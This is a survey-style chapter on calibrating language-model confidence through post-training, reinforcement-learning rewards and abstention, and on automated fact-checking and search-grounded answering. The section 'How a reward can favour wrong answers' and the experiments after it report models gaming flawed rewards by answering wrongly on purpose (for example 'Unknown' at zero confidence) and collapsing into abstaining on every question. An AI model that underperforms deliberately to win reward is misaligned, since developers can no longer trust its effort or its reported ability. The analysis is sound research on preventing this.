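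Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, measured how much post-training harms calibration on questions from medical entrance exams. Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 0.231 after post-training and Gemma 3 27B had 0.301, while the base models were generally better calibrated. To correct this without fine-tuning or graded answers, they apply temperature scaling. They choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to those of its base model, giving less weight to questions on which the two disagree. This lowered the ECE to about 0.03 for both models. Adjusting a single number removed most of the error, which suggests that post-training mainly makes the probabilities too extreme. Supervised methods would have to improve on this result to justify collecting labels.

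The strongest supervised results of 2026 build on the observation that fine-tuning itself worsens calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that ECE reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They save the model at its best-calibrated stage, start training again, and penalize predictions that move too far from the saved model's. A second penalty uses the saved model's internal features to raise the target uncertainty for questions that lie between the typical patterns of two answers.

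For Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the method cut ECE from 0.172 to 0.036, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%. The best rival was close behind at 0.040, but the gap is much wider when the answers are divided into groups of equal size, at 0.042 against 0.100. Saving a later version of the model, which was more accurate but less well calibrated, raised ECE to 0.097. This supports the idea that the early stage holds information worth keeping.

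Xie and colleagues tested language models only on multiple-choice questions, where the probability a model gives an option serves as its confidence. When they trained the model on easy science questions and tested it on common-sense ones, the method halved the expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.254 to 0.125. Unfamiliar questions remained harder, and further training can shift calibration again.

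## Reinforcement learning that rewards honest confidence

Fine-tuning on graded answers usually uses a fixed set of answers, which goes out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model keeps producing new answers for a program to grade. Developers already use it to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

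Suppose the model must also state a confidence q, and its answer has probability p of being right. The model's expected reward is p whatever the value of q, so a model that reports 99% for every answer gets the same expected reward as it would by reporting p.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence figure. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

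R = y − (q − y)².

The first term is the usual reward and the second is the Brier score, used as a penalty. A right answer at 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one at 70% earns −0.49.

The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. With p = 0.7, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average and reporting 99% earns 0.41. Honest reporting earns p² on average, so the expected reward is always higher for an answer that is more likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance. The model can't gain by answering badly on purpose, because an answer that is certain to be wrong earns at most 0.

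The threshold rule for abstaining can give 1 − t points for a right answer at threshold t and −t for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the reward equals twice the average score under this rule over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A developer can therefore train the model once and let each user choose the threshold.

### How a reward can favour wrong answers

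Many similar rewards lack this protection. The logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, but Damani and colleagues warn against using it here because it has no upper limit. With a logarithmic term, honest effort earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average, which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer at 1% confidence earns ln 0.99, or about −0.01. The model does better by writing nonsense and reporting, accurately, that it is nonsense.

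The Brier term causes the same problem if it has too much weight. With weight k, the expected reward for honest effort is p − kp(1 − p). At p = 0.5 and k = 3, this is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The table gives the chance of success p above which honest effort has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer at near-zero confidence, whose reward is about 0 in every row.

| Reward | Honest effort at p = 0.5 | Honest effort pays above |
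|---|---|---|
| Correctness − Brier score (RLCR) | 0.25 | 0% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier score | 0 | 50% |
| Correctness − 3 × Brier score | −0.25 | 67% |
| Correctness − logarithmic loss | −0.19 | 65% |
| Brier score alone, as a penalty | −0.25 | never |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards rule out such gaming in general. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They set three requirements:

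- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Reporting q = p gives the best expected reward.
- The expected reward of a model that reports honestly rises with p.

The failed rewards break the third requirement. When the second holds, the slope of the honest model's expected reward is f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. Because f rises and g falls, it is enough to check this at the lowest confidence allowed. With the logarithmic term, a right answer at 10% confidence earns −1.30 and a wrong one earns −0.11, so the reward fails. RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence, and any k above 1 fails.

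Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward that passes a slightly weaker version of this test is a weighted mix of scores for different abstention thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The weights affect which mistakes are penalized least. Some rewards penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and models trained on them tended to be more overconfident.

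#### Where gaming occurred

To see whether models find these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, with different rewards. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from two of the supplied paragraphs. In the modified version, some of those paragraphs may be missing. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain math problems. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

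| Questions | Correctness only | RLCR | Double Brier term | Logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Original HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

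On modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the double Brier term gave about a sixth fewer right answers to easy questions and less than half as many to hard ones. This fits the theory, since harder questions more often fall below the break-even point. On DeepMath-103K, the model stopped attempting to answer under both faulty rewards. Some answers that gamed the reward were just the word "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the reward was the Brier score or logarithmic loss alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

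The hard BigMath problems fit this pattern less well. The model solved only about a third of them, well below the break-even point of 50%, yet the double Brier term hardly affected its accuracy. The model may almost always solve some of these problems and never solve the others, which would leave little to gain from gaming. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when gaming begins.

The logarithmic loss can still be used if it is multiplied by about 0.19. It then meets the paper's conditions at every confidence above 0.5%, and the model trained with it showed no sign of gaming the reward. A developer can enforce that minimum by treating any lower confidence as 0.5%.

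A reward that can't be gamed may still train a model poorly, because the conditions identify the best behaviour but do not ensure that training finds it. With one of the safe rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, the model scored 33% on the easy DeepMath problems instead of 53%. Weak incentives on hard questions may be part of the reason. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward when only correctness is rewarded, 0.03 under RLCR and less than 0.02 under the hybrid.

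### The RLCR experiment

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, and trained it on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, including both, one or neither of the two relevant ones. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a second model with the usual reward. They also trained a separate classifier, itself a full-sized language model, to predict when that second model was right.

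| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

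The figures for the usual reward match those of a model that reports 100% confidence in every answer. If 63% of its answers were right, such a model would have a calibration error of 0.37 and discrimination no better than chance. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on familiar questions and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it required training and running a second model.

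On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR outperformed the classifier mainly in discrimination. Its ECE of 0.21 was less than half the 0.46 for the usual reward, but about seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues found another sign of this weakness when they sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer. Confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

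The model's written analysis of its uncertainty contributed less to calibration than the reward did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the usual reward to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR had less of an advantage in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and the separate classifier both reached an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the usual reward, but the classifier had better discrimination (0.78 against 0.67). A short round of fine-tuning on written analyses before RLCR closed the discrimination gap but reduced accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%.

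*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers at once. For a patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On a set of medical diagnoses, it used 510 tokens to give three answers, while three separate runs of an ordinary RLCR model used 1,378. However, its first answer was right in 43% of cases instead of 55%.

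### Learning to answer and learning to judge

RLCR trains one model on one combined reward, and a dispute arose in 2026 over whether this harms the model's reasoning. Most of the methods involved use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

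Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. If confident responses are more often right, making right responses more probable also raises average confidence, which is already too high. Their calculation holds accuracy fixed when measuring calibration error, but the same training step also raises accuracy, which narrows its gap with confidence. The calculation therefore shows only that the two goals can conflict.

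Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the answer only for correctness, and the confidence figure that follows only for calibration. The target for that figure is the average of the answer's own grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy than a single grade would be.

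The confidence reward in DCPO is the negative distance between the confidence the model reports and the target. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by always reporting 87.5%, although only 75% of its answers are right.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition, the model solved 32.8% of the problems when trained with RLCR, 40.0% with ordinary GRPO and 41.6% with DCPO. That year's AIME had only 30 problems, so the gap between RLCR and GRPO is about two problems. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v5, the model solved 26.7% with RLCR, 32.0% with GRPO and 31.4% with DCPO. Calibration there was slightly better with DCPO than with RLCR.

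Later comparisons did not consistently reproduce the loss. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model with several methods and tested it on 16 datasets. On mathematics, RLCR reached 65.3% accuracy, ahead of DCPO (64.7%) and the usual reward (64.2%). On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR and DCPO were almost equal in accuracy and calibration. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that RLCR reduced accuracy in mathematics by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model. The loss therefore seems to depend on the model and the training set-up, so a developer would have to measure it in each case.

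Lee and Lee keep the combined reward but also have the model report its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, their method, RL-ARC, penalizes any gap between the model's confidence in the answer and in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it penalizes confidence in the reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy in mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the improvement may come from the penalties lowering confidence in general. With a weight of 1 on each penalty, a model whose answers are right half the time earns the most reward on average by reporting 40% confidence in them. This bias helps an overconfident model but would harm one that was already well calibrated.

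Other methods separate the two tasks further. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) notes that both DCPO rewards still change the same model parameters. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a method called Rewarding Doubt first trained the model to answer and then trained its confidence. Its ECE on unfamiliar subjects was 0.24, compared with 0.31 for RLCR and 0.32 for DCPO, but it was slightly worse than both on mathematics.

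### A model's favourite numbers

Wang and colleagues trace much of the remaining error to the confidence figures a model produces before this training. They sampled ten answers per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model produces. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in 98 of 100 responses to a question that it gets right 30% of the time. In 85% of groups of eight responses, all eight will report 95%. The rewards within such a group differ only by whether the answer is right, so they give no evidence that 30% would have been a better figure. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a figure is at most proportional to how often the model uses it.

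Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC, because the model had mostly shifted between a few confidence values it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the average confidence of Qwen3-14B stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps with an RLCR-style reward, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The training was only lightly tuned, so the result shows that calibration can fail to emerge, but not that it usually fails.

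Wang and colleagues fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning so that it has more confidence levels to choose from. This stage, CalibSFT, samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence, which is the average of the answer's grade and the question's success rate. It then selects equal numbers of examples for each target value, since 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers but does not learn to reproduce the reasoning that led to them.

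CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. On unfamiliar subjects, their ECEs ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without it and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it. Given this better starting point, joint and separate training produced similar calibration. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning did worse, with an ECE of 0.25 and a lower AUROC than the original model.

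### Rewards for abstaining

A developer can also reward the model for abstaining instead of for stating a confidence figure. The simplest scheme gives partial credit for "I don't know". With a credit of 0.5, the model should in theory answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

In practice, training often makes the model abstain too much. If six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain, the average reward is 0.125, and abstaining earns well above that. A model that can't yet solve such problems soon abstains instead of attempting them. Once all eight responses abstain, they all earn the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this with Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where rewards of 0.5 or more for abstaining drove the abstention rate to 100%. Qwen3-8B, which solved most of the problems, almost never abstained.

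UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other and sets the reward for abstaining separately, based on the mix of responses. It encourages abstaining when there are four right answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, but discourages it when there are three right, one wrong and four abstentions. On the mathematics questions that the models chose to answer, accuracy rose from 19% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 75% to 80% for Qwen3-8B. On general questions, a score that also accounts for right answers lost to abstention fell slightly for both models.

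Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, deal with the collapse by changing what training maximizes. With a reward of c for abstaining, their objective is

(1 − c) ln(chance of a right answer) + c ln(chance of avoiding a wrong one).

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the problem. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting, c = 0.8, reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model abstained on nearly three quarters of the problems. But the objective does not enforce a strict threshold. If a problem has a 10% chance of success, the best policy at c = 0.8 is still to attempt it about 22% of the time.

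*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to all such training. It compares methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered, because a model can reduce its errors by answering less. One method it tests is TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On the questions where the trained model abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. Using semantic entropy to decide when the original model should abstain gave almost the same figure, 84.6%. The trained model still made fewer errors, mainly because it had also learned to answer better.

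Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore train a model for accuracy alone, then fit a separate confidence estimator and withhold answers whose estimated confidence falls below a threshold. They tested this on three open models and three sets of factual questions, using a probe of the model's internal features as the estimator. The method's average error rate among the answers given was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL at the same coverage, 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than with UCPO. The margin over TruthRL is small, and the method won only 17 of the 27 comparisons. The method also lets a developer change how cautious the system is without retraining it.

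This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that adding a classifier after GRPO barely improved calibration. Their classifier used only statistics about the generated tokens, whereas the probe uses the model's internal features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but that a probe refitted afterwards could still separate right answers from wrong ones.

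### Targets from entropy instead of grades

A single grade is a crude target for confidence because it is always 0 or 1. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) replace the grade with a measure of how much the model's answers vary. They sample several answers to each question and measure how similar their meanings are, using numerical representations of the texts. The entropy of these similarities is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and highest if they are unrelated.

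Entropy is not a probability, so the method converts it into an estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong. It uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to a set of graded answers. The model receives a higher reward the closer its stated uncertainty is to this estimate. Training does not affect the answers, which the model has written beforehand, so it cannot increase its reward by answering badly.

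Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and search questions and compared their reward, which uses entropy targets, with a Brier score based on grades. The ECE was 0.07 with entropy targets and 0.16 with the Brier reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, the ECE was 0.03 with entropy targets and 0.33 with the Brier reward. Entropy targets did not improve discrimination, which was 0.82 against 0.83 for the Brier reward on familiar questions and 0.67 for both on GSM8K. They tested only one model and did not compare their reward with the full RLCR method, which also trains the answers.

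Entropy targets still miss mistakes a model makes consistently. They reduce the need for graded answers but don't remove it, because Platt scaling requires some. Jenane and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade those answers.

### The need for gradable answers

All of these methods depend on a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, and, as in fine-tuning, the model learns to predict which answers that program will accept. If the program rejects one in ten right answers because of their wording, a model that is right 80% of the time will learn to report 72% confidence. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly, so their model learned to predict exact matches. Allowing several answers does not solve the problem, since Puri and colleagues still need a list of accepted diagnoses for each patient.

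Tan and colleagues note that their theory covers only answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, not a summary with one error or a mostly sound explanation. They also leave open what a model should do when the question lacks the necessary information. The model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or give its best guess with confidence near 0%. Modified HotpotQA keeps the same reference answer after the relevant paragraphs are removed. A grader that accepts only this answer marks "not enough information" as wrong, which trains the model to guess.

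## Checking claims against search results and documents

Training methods need graded answers, but most text requested from chatbots has no reference answer to grade it against. The alternative is to compare the text with outside sources. Automated fact-checkers do this by splitting the text into single claims, making each claim understandable on its own, writing search queries, retrieving passages, judging each claim against the passages, and combining the verdicts into a score.

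### One biography, step by step

Consider an invented biography of the kind a model might write:

> Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon. Her half-brother, Edward VI, succeeded their father in 1549. After Henry annulled his first marriage, she lost her place in the line of succession. As a girl, she kept a tame fox.

The text is first split into separate claims because true and false statements often share a sentence. For example, a sentence might correctly say that Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII but give the wrong year instead of 1547. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported statements. A language model usually does the splitting, and it can leave out an error. If it drops the year from the example, only true claims remain. In *MERMAID*, Cao, He and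 colleagues (2026) checked 200 claims that their system had broken into subject, relation and object. They found errors in 1.5% of the subjects, 4% of the relations and 7.3% of the objects.

The next step replaces pronouns and other references with names, since nobody can check "she kept a tame fox" without knowing who "she" is. A wrong replacement can make a true claim false, as when the model mistakes another Mary for Mary, Queen of Scots, in a statement about her father. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 mistakes by their fact-checker and traced 20 of them to claims that were unclear, ambiguous or subjective, including one about the number of sons "he" had.

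The system then writes search queries. A query that repeats the error, such as "Edward VI 1549", may return pages about the rebellions of that year instead of the date of his accession. Some claims need several searches in order. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, give the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". The evidence is in separate passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. A search for the original claim can easily miss the last passage because it mentions neither Acme nor its founder.

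Retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the query or by similarity of meaning, and neither method is always better. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared the two. On expert-written biomedical claims, a system based on meaning found 73% of the relevant documents in its top five results, and word matching found 22%. On claims from the open web, word matching found 13% and the system based on meaning found 7%. Evidence can also be on an unexpected page. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore as a member of staff, but the article on Arbore does not, and a human checker working for Min and colleagues wrongly marked the claim that he worked there as unsupported.

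Another language model then reads the claim and the passages and gives a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an error at this step. The claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, and their system retrieved a sentence stating that it does. The judging model reasoned correctly that this refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule found no passage to support that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". Judging models can also be too literal, as when one in the FIRE experiments rejected a claim about "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the evidence used the name "Word-Cross Puzzle".

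A system that avoided all these mistakes would return the following verdicts.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mary I was a daughter of Henry VIII | supported |
| Mary I was a daughter of Catherine of Aragon | supported |
| Catherine of Aragon was Henry VIII's first wife | supported |
| Edward VI was Mary I's half-brother | supported |
| Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII | supported |
| Edward VI became king in 1549 | contradicted |
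| Mary I lost her place in the succession after Henry VIII annulled his first marriage | supported |
| Mary I kept a tame fox as a girl | undecided |

The last step is to combine the verdicts. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced, is the share of claims that the source supports, here 6/8 or 75%. It assumes that support is never debatable, that the source does not contradict itself and that every claim matters equally, so the claim about the fox counts as much as the one about the queen's parentage. The score also treats the contradicted date and the undecided claim about the fox alike, although the date is a known error and the claim about the fox could be true. It does not penalize omissions either. The first sentence alone would score 100%, and the full biography loses no points for leaving out that Mary became queen.

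### From FActScore to MERMAID

Min and colleagues first had people check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and prompts a model to judge whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. This agreement is only a weak test of the individual verdicts, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out in an average. Labelling claims at random gives a score of 50%, which is within nine points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

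Two later systems search the web instead of Wikipedia. FacTool has a model write several queries at once, and can also call a code interpreter for other kinds of claims. SAFE writes its queries one after another, so each can build on earlier results, but it runs a fixed number of searches even for simple claims.

In FIRE, the system of Xie, Xing and colleagues, the model gives a verdict at each step if it is confident enough and otherwise writes another query, so the number of searches varies, up to a limit. They compared the systems on 559 claims from chatbot answers that people had labelled true or false. All the systems in the table used GPT-4o. The agreement rates are calculated from the published results, and the costs cover all 559 claims.

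| System | Agreement with human labels | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every claim true | 67% | none | none |
| FacTool | 69% | $28.43 | 2.9 hours |
| SAFE | 79% | $9.27 | 4.6 hours |
| FIRE | 79% | $3.95 | 1.3 hours |
| FIRE without search | 78% | $1.70 | 1.0 hours |

SAFE cost about 1.7 cents per claim. Human checking in the FActScore study cost 10 to 15 cents per claim, but that included correcting the automatic splitting of text into claims. FIRE matched SAFE's agreement at less than half the cost. Xie, Xing and colleagues emphasize that FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5, but those savings are for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

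Without any search (last row), the model did almost as well as with it. Search raised agreement from 79% to 84% on one of the three datasets and slightly lowered it on the other two. In a separate test, forcing the model to search at least once didn't help either. GPT-4o could evidently judge many of these claims from its training alone, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well the systems check obscure or recent facts, for which people most need a fact-checker.

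Loki is an open-source tool that breaks a statement into small queries, searches the web and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence, so a person can see why it reached a verdict. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, used it to check individual steps of a model's reasoning, such as the false statement that the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992. They flagged a step as an error whenever the sources conflicted or Loki found none. This rule catches more errors but also flags true statements that nobody has written about.

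MERMAID adds a memory that stores the evidence it finds under the names of the people and things involved, and it checks this memory before searching again. A passage retrieved for the claim about Mary's father might also settle the one about her half-brother. Across five datasets, the memory cut tool calls from 1,840 to 948. Accuracy improved only slightly over earlier systems, as measured by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed claims and false alarms and gives true and false claims equal weight. With GPT-4o, MERMAID scored 0.80 against FIRE's 0.77 on one dataset and 0.77 against 0.76 on two others.

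Such small differences may mean little, because the human labels are unreliable. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 166 cases in which MERMAID's verdict differed from the label. They judged MERMAID correct in about half and the label correct in about a third, and could not decide the rest. They were judging their own system and did not review cases where its verdict matched the label, so the review cannot establish MERMAID's true accuracy. But Xie, Xing and colleagues also attributed 44 of the 135 mistakes they examined to bad labels or to claims that were not properly checkable.

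### Missing evidence and misused evidence

Developers who want a more accurate fact-checker can improve either the search or the judgement, and the evidence on which matters more looks contradictory at first. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced retrieved passages with ones that people had selected as relevant. Poor evidence can even be worse than none, as when language models checking climate claims from social media did worse with retrieved passages than without them. The best results came from models trained to predict the label from the claim alone, which suggests that some labels could be guessed from the wording.

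Pavlíček and colleagues tracked the evidence through each stage of checking 293 claims, using one open model with 9 billion parameters. They first used small collections of passages that annotators had picked out, where a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have called true or false. In 33 of these cases, the judging model had received all the evidence, so more searching could not have helped. It abstained in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the automatic rules then overturned.

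When the researchers switched to the full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Retrieval was now a serious problem, which agrees with Usmanova and colleagues. Letting the model plan its searches or run extra ones did not recover the loss. In the smaller collections, such methods had already used two to nine times as many model calls. A larger model might search better than this one.

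### Answers written with search

Many chatbots now search before they answer, so they do part of the checking while writing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works with 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory. Some require several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search engine. The table's figures for wrong answers come from subtracting the right and declined answers from the total.

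| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% | 4.0 |

GPT-5 mini is the least accurate of the four models but gives the fewest false answers, a similar pattern to its results against o4-mini on SimpleQA. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on these questions was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, counting declined questions as errors. The reduction was about 50% when counting only wrong answers. Doroshenko (2026) reported a new high of 85.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Stronger models have since appeared, so the best current score is probably higher.

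Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were unlikely to change within five years. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, instead tested 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its series, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

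Luna answered 54% of such prompts from snippets, the short extracts shown with search results, without opening a page. When Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open configurations identical search results, the share of answers based only on snippets ranged from 3% to 76%. Snippet-only answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Most answers were still right, and accuracy with search on plain questions was between 86% and 95%.

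Models may open pages for some kinds of questions and not others, which could explain the link between reading and accuracy. To test this, Walters and colleagues used 50 sports claims that named a player's former club, and gave each model either a list of search results or the text of the right Wikipedia page. With only the list, Gemma 4 31B accepted the false claim in 14 of 50 cases and opened no page in any of those 14. With the page in its prompt, it never accepted the claim. gpt-oss-20b accepted the claim in 11 of 47 cases with the list and 1 of 50 with the page. This suggests that Gemma's errors came from not reading the pages. The result for gpt-oss-20b is less clear, because the set-up did not let models open every page on the list.

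Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 false claims when given the page. To see why, Walters and colleagues estimated how strongly the model favoured the old and new clubs at each layer of its network. In the failed cases, the model favoured the new club in the upper layers but switched to the old one at the end. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to override what it had learned in training. These estimates describe what happens inside the model but do not prove the cause, because the researchers did not alter the layers to test it.

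### What a "supported" verdict means

A "supported" verdict means that a model judged the claim to agree with a source, but the source may be wrong. In an example from Xie, Xing and colleagues, the retrieved evidence listed more than 430 mammal species in the Amazon, when the correct figure was 427. A model that reads this evidence correctly will approve a false claim. Pages may also be out of date or contain false content that someone planted.

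The model's judgement is a second source of error. Cheng and colleagues tested language models as judges on 320 long responses that people had also rated. Each response was written from a supplied document and passed only if the document supported every claim in it. The published rates imply that people found at least one unsupported claim in 68 responses. GPT-5 caught 46 of these, but it also rejected 69 of the 252 good responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected only 42 of the good responses but caught only 33 of the bad ones. About one in nine of the responses that GPT-5 approved still contained an unsupported claim. Judging a single short claim is easier, but errors add up when a text contains many claims.

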